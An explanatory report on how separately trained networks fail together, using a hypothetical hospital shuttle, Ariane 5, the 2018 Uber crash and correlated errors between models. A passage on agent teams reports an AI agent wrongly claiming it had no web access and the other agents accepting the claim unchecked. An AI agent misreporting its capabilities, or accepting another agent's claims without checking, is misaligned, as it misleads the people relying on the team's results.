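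For example, a man may be standing still beside the shuttle's route. The detector finds him in every image, and every box passes the detector's test, which normally requires only that a box overlap the true outline well enough. But the edges of the box move by a few pixels between images. When the connecting code converts the boxes into positions on the ground, the man seems to move 0.2 metres between images taken 0.2 seconds apart, a speed of one metre per second. In supplier C's hand-corrected recordings, people who moved at that speed were walking. The forecast may therefore show him stepping into the road, causing the shuttle to brake unnecessarily.

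If the detector fails to detect a walking person for several images, the code that matches objects between images may start a new history, so the predictor receives no record of the person's past movement. The software in the Uber test car that crashed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed.

The classifier has a similar problem with the pieces of image that the detector cuts out. Networks often learn to rely on incidental features. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Supplier B's classifier learned from whole photographs, so it may partly recognise a bicycle by the street around it, which a tight box removes.

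Training the path predictor further on the detector's real output would probably recover much of the lost accuracy, but it needs labelled data from the site, access to the predictor's parameters and a licence that allows training. It also ties the predictor to one version of the detector, so improving the detector later causes a new distribution shift.

### Ariane 5

The best-known case of a component failing outside its original limits is the loss of the first Ariane 5, which involved no neural networks. On 4 June 1996 the rocket, Europe's new heavy launcher, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried four scientific satellites and no people. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its report the following month.

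Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and motion, ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the system before launch and had no purpose after Ariane 5 lifted off, but it kept running during the first part of the flight because this had been useful on Ariane 4 when a countdown stopped late. It converted a value related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a number above 32,767. The value never exceeded that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different early path and built up horizontal speed much faster, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

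The unit then sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. As with the wheelchair labelled "other", the same data meant different things in the two components, and this mismatch turned a software fault into the loss of the rocket.

The engineers found seven conversions that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was correct for Ariane 4. According to the board, the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the system's specification, so nothing in the requirements prompted anyone to recheck these assumptions against the new flight path.

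A reviewer who had the new trajectory could have found the limit of 32,767 by reading the code, whereas a neural network's limits aren't written anywhere. The supplier of a detector can list the conditions in its training data but can't give the shuttle company a number above which the detector stops working.

### Updates that improve a part and damage the whole

A working system can get worse when one of its parts changes. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that takes another model's miscalibrated output as input and adapts to the miscalibration in training. When someone later corrects that output, the model suddenly gets worse because it depended on the error.

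The same can happen with hand-written code. Suppose the shuttle's programmers noticed that half-hidden pedestrians get a detector score of about 0.35, so they wrote code to discard boxes scoring below 0.3. Supplier A then releases a new version that finds more objects and gives properly calibrated scores, and half-hidden pedestrians now score about 0.25. The new detector is better by every test supplier A runs, but the shuttle now discards the boxes around people stepping out from behind parked ambulances.

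Sculley and colleagues recommend freezing a copy of the input until engineers have checked the new version, though they acknowledge that frozen copies go stale. A shuttle company can freeze a network that runs on its own computer, but usually not one it uses through a paid online service.

Inside a company, the people who change a network may not know who uses it. Sculley and colleagues call such users "undeclared consumers" and observe that engineers tend to take whatever signal is most convenient, especially under deadline pressure. For example, if someone at the shuttle company uses the detector's boxes to decide when the doors may open, a threshold that the driving team raises to reduce false braking will also affect the doors, and the driving team has no reason to test them.

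The usual tools for tracking training don't help much with connecting separately trained networks. Peldszus and colleagues used the program MLflow to record the training of the networks in their student race car. It stored and compared results for each network separately, but had no support for managing them as one system. Retraining makes this worse, because five saved versions of each of three networks give 125 possible combinations, and a record of each network's best result doesn't show which combination is best.

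### Networks competing for one processor

A correct forecast that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. In *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems*, Buttazzo (2024) explains that developers built the common neural network software and chips for uses where timing isn't critical. When several networks share a processor, each normally runs without interruption, so an urgent task has to wait if a less important one has just started, a problem called priority inversion.

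Suppose the shuttle company adds a network that counts free seats and takes 150 milliseconds to run on the same processor as the detector. If a new camera image arrives just after the seat counter has started, the detector waits nearly 150 milliseconds, during which a shuttle moving at 20 kilometres per hour covers about 0.8 metres. Supplier A measured the detector's speed on a processor that ran nothing else, so its figures are correct for that setup but don't include this delay.

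The delay can also grow with the number of objects detected, because the classifier runs once for each box. If each run takes 8 milliseconds, five boxes take 40 milliseconds and forty take 320. The shuttle therefore reacts most slowly outside the main entrance at visiting time, when it encounters the most people.

Buttazzo describes one known solution, a design that breaks a network into stages so that a more urgent task can interrupt it between them. The design uses a laser scanner's distance measurements to process nearby objects first, and the network can return a rougher answer early if time is short. The design requires access to the network's internals, which a licensed product may not allow.

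Engineers can calculate a worst-case time for each stage of a chain. In *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*, Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020) proposed treating quality the same way, with a guaranteed minimum for every stage and a target for the total. They acknowledged that no tools existed to determine such minimums for learned components, and called developing them a major but unavoidable task. Their model also adds up the quality of the stages as if earlier results had no effect on later ones. They described this as a limitation to be removed in later work, but the effect of earlier results on later ones is the main difficulty when the networks are unrelated.

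### Feedback loops

The shuttle's movement also changes the next camera image. When the shuttle brakes, its front dips and the camera points lower, so a person ahead appears higher in the image. If the connecting code estimates distance from a person's height in the image, as simple systems do, the person seems farther away. The planner releases the brakes, the front rises, the person seems close again, and the planner brakes again. Each network may be working normally, and a test on stored images would not show the problem, because stored images don't react to the brakes.

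Control engineers met loops like this in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings while running. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem in these controllers called "bursting". During long quiet periods, the input varied too little to keep the settings accurate, so they drifted until the system suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied enough information to correct the settings, and the system became stable again. Designers could not predict bursting because it happened only when the controller was running the real equipment.

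Other loops run through the training data. Sculley and colleagues call a loop direct when a model influences the selection of its own future training data. The shuttle company might save only the images in which the detector found something and have those labelled to train the next version. People the detector missed in the other images would never reach the training set, so each new version would tend to miss the same kinds of people.

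In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two stock-trading models at different firms, where a bug in one changes the other's behaviour. At the hospital, two shuttles from different companies might meet on a narrow path and each wait because it predicts that the other will move first.

### Measured failures in teams of language models

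No one seems to have published a count of how often these mechanisms occur in vehicles, but there are recent counts for systems of several large language models, which are networks that produce text. Developers turn such a model into an "agent" by giving it a task and tools, such as a web browser. Teams of agents write messages to each other, so researchers can read the whole exchange.

The first large collection of failures is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *MASIF* (2026), they analysed 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports that 75.3 percent of the runs had at least one of these failures and 53.3 percent had a misalignment between agents, meaning that one agent's work didn't fit what another had asked for.

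The second paper also fitted a version of the chain calculation to these data, assuming that every handoff between agents has the same independent chance of going wrong. In ChatDev, one of the frameworks, a typical run had 14 handoffs, and 62.1 percent of runs showed misalignment. If all 14 handoffs succeeded in the other 37.9 percent, the probability that each one succeeds is 0.379^(1/14), or about 93 percent. A failure rate of about 7 percent per handoff is therefore enough to cause a failure in most runs. The estimate depends on handoffs failing independently and at the same rate, and the largest framework, with 597 runs, had to be left out because its records don't show which agents passed work to which.

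*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same tools and computing budget. Its most quoted result is that independent agents, whose results a program combines without checking, amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and that a coordinating agent which checks them reduces this to 4.4. These factors estimate how much extra computation the coordination failures cause. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

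The effect also depended strongly on the task. On financial research questions, success rose from 34.9 percent for one agent to 63.1 percent for a team with a coordinator. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, it fell from 56.8 percent for one agent to 17.0 percent for a team of independent agents. Driving is more like the Minecraft tasks, although the comparison is loose. Each combination used a single model, so the study measures the effect of splitting up work but not the effect of mixing unrelated networks.

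In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had small teams of openly available models debate questions in medicine, finance, programming and other fields. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers used a language model to label the errors in 3,211 of the failed debates, checked a sample of the labels against human judgments, and compared the failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 percent, and 91.2 percent of the successful debates contained some error. The big difference was that 94 percent of the failed debates included a failure to correct an earlier mistake, compared with 37 percent of the successful ones.

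This is directly relevant to the shuttle, whose chain has no step where one network could correct another. Pitre and colleagues also found that, among teams that failed, those made up of copies of one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more recovery failures. They suggest that identical models coordinate easily but share blind spots. Mixing models therefore seems to make communication harder and recovery easier, at least in debates, where every agent works on the same question.

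Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied the setup closest to a system of unrelated networks in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each with private documents and tools. The agents used recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. No agent in any run went back to a source, unprompted, to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it had no web access because its built-in browser was off. It could have fetched pages another way, but the other agents accepted the report and stopped trying. The researchers conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the rules for exchanging messages force a check. They designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the runs don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use.

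A case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows the same gap in a sequential arrangement. The chain produced a confident probability because no later stage had checked whether the evidence from the earlier stages was substantive. Language models can be told to ask for the evidence, but the shuttle's path predictor has no input through which it could receive the original image.

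### One network trained end to end

Many of these mechanisms come from the boundaries between networks, so one solution is to train a single network from camera image to steering. It would have no labels to reconcile or scores to convert, and it wouldn't lose information at each step. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* points out that a detector in a modular system usually passes on only a box and a label and drops the rest of the scene. A box marked "pedestrian" doesn't show, for example, that the person is looking at a phone.

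The evidence that joint training makes driving safer is weaker than the argument for it. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported that their jointly trained system, UniAD, forecast and planned more accurately than earlier systems on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. But Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that a simple network given only the car's own motion, and no camera images, scored about as well on the same kind of planning test. Most of the recorded cars were driving straight ahead, and nothing in a recording reacts to the network's decisions, so a good score on such a test is poor evidence for either joint or separate training.

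The 2026 comparison doesn't settle the question. It is one author's review of published work, without new driving tests, and it lists the lack of standard benchmarks as an obstacle to a fair comparison. It proposes twelve yes-or-no criteria for choosing a design, which matched the designs of seven out of ten published driving systems. This shows that the criteria resemble what developers already do, but it isn't evidence about which design causes fewer crashes.

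The drawbacks of a single network are easier to establish. With separate networks, the shuttle company can replay the images after a near miss and check whether there was a box around the person, what label the classifier returned, and where the forecast put her two seconds later. Usually one of these checks will identify a part that the company can replace or add a rule for. With a single network, the engineers have only an image and a steering command, and they have to guess what happened in between. Systems such as UniAD produce intermediate results that help engineers find a fault, but to repair it they have to retrain the network, which may change its behaviour in situations that were fine before. Joint training therefore moves the entanglement inside one network, where there is no connecting code to examine.

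Inspection also has limits in a chain, because an engineer can see every intermediate value and still not find a faulty part. When the boxes around the standing man moved by a few pixels, the detector passed its test and the path predictor was accurate on the kind of data its supplier had promised it would handle.

A company with a 26-week deadline has little real choice. Training one network for the hospital's paths would require recordings of many hours of good driving there, including rare situations, and the plan that included data collection already took 42 weeks. A smaller step would be to run the licensed detector and classifier on a few weeks of images from the site and test the path predictor on their output. This wouldn't remove any of the mismatches, but the company would learn before the opening that the 97 percent in supplier C's brochure drops to 90 percent on its own shuttle.

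## What does the 2018 Uber test-car crash show?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driverless software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Like the hospital shuttle, the car detected objects, labelled them, predicted their paths and planned its own path around the predictions. The crash clearly shows how an error can pass from one stage to the next, though it is a poor example of unrelated networks because Uber's own division wrote most of the software.

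The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the technical side. Both rely on data provided by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), which developed the software.

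### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, on a road with a 45 mph limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg. She was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead and walking from left to right, towards the car's lane. The software tracked her from then until the impact. Its records show how it labelled her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
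| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

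The first label came from the radar and the rest from the lidar, a laser scanner on the roof. "Other" meant an object that the software could not identify. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### How an unstable label became a wrong prediction

ATG's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, which was a list of its earlier positions. The goal depended on the label, so an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of driving along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software predicted it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the tracking history and treated the object as new.

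At 2.6 seconds before impact, for example, the label changed to "bicycle". With no history to work from, the software predicted that the bicycle would stay still. A tenth of a second later the label was the same, which gave the software a very short history and a goal, so it predicted that the bicycle would ride along the left lane, parallel to the car. By then the car had been detecting Herzberg for three seconds, and she had been walking across the road the whole time.

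The pedestrian's earlier positions would have been enough to predict her path. Based on the NTSB's lane widths, she walked about 10 feet between the first detection and entering the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, a pace of about 6 feet per second. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at that pace she would reach the car's lane 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before impact. The car's data place her partly in its lane 1.5 seconds before impact. This estimate is rough, but it uses only information that the car had collected while there was still time to stop.

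The planning software made things worse. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it received data classifying Herzberg as a stationary object partly in the car's lane, and it planned to steer past her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that path no longer avoided her.

The labels weren't absurd, since a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a bicycle. The planner needed only her likely path to avoid her, whatever her label. But a rule discarded her tracking history, so the uncertain label led to a wrong prediction of where she was going.

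The software also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, which contributed to the crash. It could have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB held that ATG should have anticipated people crossing outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its test drivers told investigators that they regularly met people crossing there or elsewhere outside crosswalks, and ATG used motorised dummies to train the drivers for such encounters.

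After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to ATG, this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. ATG's own test therefore suggests that the sensors had recorded enough to avoid the crash. It doesn't show how much keeping an object's history helped on its own, because the new version included other changes, evidently including a better classifier.

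### Why the car didn't brake

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, took no action to avoid the collision for one second. ATG called this "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the software's normal limits allowed. During that second the software checked whether the danger was real, and the employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over. The software did not warn her when the delay began.

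If the danger remained, the car braked when braking up to the limit would prevent the collision. When it wouldn't, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gently, and it never braked hard just to make the impact less severe. In Herzberg's case, the car did the latter. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, the driver took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The driver braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

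ATG told the NTSB that it added the pause because the software might make violent manoeuvres to avoid dangers that didn't exist. That is a real risk. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents ATG recorded for its self-driving cars over the previous year and a half, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the records don't show whether sudden braking caused any of these. The NTSB accepted that a short pause may be reasonable in software under development, but concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

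Removing only the pause would probably not have saved Herzberg. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds were left. By rough arithmetic, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The braking limits and the four seconds of wrong predictions mattered more than the pause.

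### The Volvo system that ATG switched off

The car also had Volvo's City Safety system, which might have prevented the crash. City Safety can recognise pedestrians and cyclists, warns of an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't react. It worked when a person was driving, but switched off automatically whenever ATG's software took control. Volvo had given ATG the access it needed to set this up.

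Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems could not run together. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The module that controls the brakes also had no way to choose between braking commands if both systems sent one. Neither problem involved neural networks. Each system was sound enough to use separately, but nobody had designed them to work together in the same car.

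Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, with slightly different walking speeds and crossing angles, to estimate what City Safety would have done. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for Herzberg to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo tested its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also says City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, and Uber's car was going slightly faster. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model and speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90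 might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

City Safety started braking only 0.2 seconds before ATG's software recognised the emergency. The big difference was in how the two systems responded. ATG's software could brake at up to 0.71 g, while tests by the Tempe police found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. City Safety would also brake even when it could not avoid a collision entirely. The NTSB found that ATG had disabled the Volvo functions without fully replacing them, and that its own software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's.

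The conflict was also fixable. Before ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority. Both systems then stayed on. The investigation doesn't show how long this work took or whether ATG had considered it before the crash. Switching off City Safety was presumably much quicker, and it seemed acceptable as long as a person was watching the road.

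### Did a deadline affect the testing?

Uber planned to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Fortune (2018), which relied on reporting by the *New York Times*. In February its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that driverless cars would join Uber's network "much sooner than you would expect", according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Uber death is investigated, its chief faces a crossroads* (2018). Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, planned to open a driverless taxi service in the Phoenix area the same year.

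Khosrowshahi was also due to visit the Phoenix operation in April, and local managers wanted to give him a ride without glitches, according to a version of the *New York Times* report published by Autofile, a New Zealand trade magazine. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* adds that the route was meant to include difficult and unpredictable conditions, with no driver intervention. Uber cancelled the visit and said the cancellation was unrelated to the crash.

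Uber's cars were not close to ready. According to 12 News, a Phoenix television station, they were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the driver, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles on Californian roads. The figures come from different roads, and one group of Uber's drivers was putting its cars through "stress" situations, which would lower the average, but a gap of more than 400 times is hard to explain by test conditions alone.

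The most direct claim that pressure changed the software comes from unnamed employees, who told Business Insider that engineers were under pressure to "tune" the car for a smoother ride before a big year-end demonstration, and that the car therefore did not respond to everything it detected. This resembles action suppression, which ATG justified to the NTSB on safety grounds. Both explanations could be true, because braking for imaginary obstacles endangers the traffic behind and makes the ride unpleasant. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that Robbie Miller emailed top management to warn of frequent accidents, and that the email later leaked to the news site The Information. In ATG's own records, though, its car struck something in only two of the 37 crashes and incidents.

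According to Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*, Eric Meyhofer, who led Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, told the Associated Press that Uber would remove the safety drivers on about the same timetable as its competitors, but only if the cars proved safe.

The NTSB did not name a launch date or a demonstration as a factor in the crash. The nearest thing to schedule pressure in its files is a staffing decision. Until autumn 2017, ATG had two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the software's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to one person. ATG told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made the note-taking easier. Some employees were worried about the change, according to Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free*. More test driving helps a company that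 wants to launch by the end of the year, but ATG did not mention the launch in its explanation.

According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG's internal audit after the crash recommended that the company "consistently require" software to pass tests on a closed track and tests without a car before it went on the road. The wording suggests that ATG hadn't always done this, but it doesn't indicate why.

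The evidence shows that Uber had a deadline and a planned demonstration, and several people inside the company described pressure. It is plausible that the deadline influenced the decision to use one driver. Only anonymous sources link it to the braking design. Nobody has produced evidence linking it to the rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history, which is the fault most relevant to connected components.

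### Cause, law and later changes

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react.

The NTSB also found that ATG contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing drivers ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. ATG had no safety division or formal safety plan, and managers rarely watched the videos of drivers. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a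 crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

The investigators put the driver first in explaining the crash, which counts against treating it simply as a software failure. But ATG's design depended on her to handle the hardest emergencies. She had already completed that route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the research that the NTSB reviewed consistently found that people are very bad at watching automation for rare failures.

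The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms. Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk took over the criminal case because the local prosecutor had a possible conflict of interest, and in March 2019 she wrote that she found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because her case never went to trial, no court decided how much ATG's software or management had contributed to the death.

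Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away. ATG removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it had tested the new settings only at low speed. It also set up a separate safety department run by managers with experience in the field. In December 2020 Uber sold ATG to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

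### How well the crash fits the subject

The record is fairly clear about which companies built the parts, but vague about which parts were learned. Velodyne's lidar unit and the radars did the first stage of processing on their own data. ATG's software handled the camera images, combined the three kinds of data, labelled objects, predicted paths and planned the driving. The NTSB mentions machine learning only as a general feature of such systems and doesn't identify any component as a neural network. The classifier very probably was one, because neural networks are a standard tool for recognising objects in sensor data. The rule that discarded the history sounds more like ordinary hand-written code.

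The path-prediction failure therefore doesn't show that unrelated networks caused the crash. Nothing in the files indicates that the classifier and the predictor came from different suppliers, or from separate teams that didn't talk to each other. The only documented conflict between systems from different companies is between ATG's software and City Safety. That conflict fits the pattern of an integrator combining products that weren't designed to work together, but the NTSB doesn't mention a neural network in City Safety or name its software supplier.

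The history rule is still a warning for the hospital shuttle, whose connecting code also builds a history of positions for each object. Suppose that code starts a new history whenever supplier B's label changes. The classifier is right in 98 percent of cases, and the shuttle processes five images a second, so the classifier would label a person 28 times in 5.6 seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong label would be 1 − 0.98^28, or about 43 percent. A single wrong label can erase the history twice, once when it appears and again when the correct label returns. A network tends to repeat a mistake over several images, so the label would probably switch less often than this. The accuracy figure in supplier B's brochure doesn't include how often the label switches, but the company could measure that by running the classifier on video from the hospital's paths.

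## Do several different networks make a system safer than one?

The hospital shuttle has one detector, so if it misses a person, no other part of the shuttle can correct the mistake. An obvious remedy is to license a second detector from another supplier and run both on every image as redundant networks.

Spares work well for hardware because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study from the late 1980s, points out that this doesn't apply directly to software, which fails because of faults in its design. A copy of a program has the same faults, which is why both of Ariane 5's inertial units failed within moments of each other.

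In *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy*, Doran, Ielpo and colleagues examined running one neural network on two processors for factory equipment. Comparing the two outputs can reveal a faulty processor, but if the network mistakes a person for a shadow, both copies will make the same mistake. The comparison was also difficult because two similar boards took different amounts of time to process the same images, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

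### What correlation does to the arithmetic

Suppose two different detectors each miss a person with probability p = 0.01. If they fail independently, both miss the same person with probability p², or 0.0001, a hundredfold improvement for the price of a second licence.

Correlated failure, the tendency of different networks to fail on the same inputs, reduces this gain. The correlation r measures how much more often the two fail together than chance predicts, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same people. For two networks with the same failure probability:

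P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.3, this is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0031. Both detectors miss a person about 31 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The second detector still helps, because one detector alone would miss a person more than three times as often as the pair does. But when one detector misses someone, the other misses the same person about 31 percent of the time, rather than the 1 percent expected with independent errors.

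More accurate networks don't solve this. With p = 0.0001 and r still at 0.3, both networks fail together with probability 0.00003, which is 3,000 times the rate if their failures were independent. At that r, a second network can't reduce misses by more than a factor of about 3.3, however accurate both are. To keep the joint failure rate within twice the independent rate at p = 0.01, r has to be about 0.01 or lower.

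### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Long before anyone put neural networks in vehicles, software engineers argued about whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority's output. Supporters of this method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

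In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared 241 output values per test with those of a heavily tested reference program.

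Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For example, a programmer can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which has to be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Common faults occurred in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. One hypothesis in the paper is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people make mistakes in the same places.

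Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They said that the programming process was casual, the programs were small and 200 tests were too few. They also cited their own stricter study, which found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, which only decided whether a program could enter the experiment. They also argued that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input.

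The best answer to the critics was to repeat the experiment. The NASA-led study did so with 20 programs from four universities, and its team included John Kelly, one of the critics. It also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Neither experiment shows that voting is useless. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed in 0.07 percent of tests on average, while a group of three with a majority vote failed in 0.004 percent, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed in roughly 0.0001 percent. Knight and Leveson concluded only that reliability estimates that assume independence may be far too optimistic.

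### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The study used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language or the AI tool often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

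Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and voting works well against a single outlier. Voting did not correct the shared mistake, so the worst groups of three failed 419 times.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covered 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among three programs gave 43 percent of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and voting among five gave 44 percent. The figure fell below 30 percent when one model had written all the programs. Using different models therefore helps, but five of them raised the share of fully correct solutions only from 88 to 91 percent.

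### Do networks from different developers make the same errors?

Those studies tested code that networks wrote, while others compared the networks' own answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. With three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. Among 71 models, the average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same basic design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. This is evidence against the hope that r will fall as networks improve.

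Random choice is a lenient baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting to anyone with partial knowledge. The reason for the agreement hardly matters for redundancy, since shared errors can defeat a vote whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to shared errors, but giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably contributed too.

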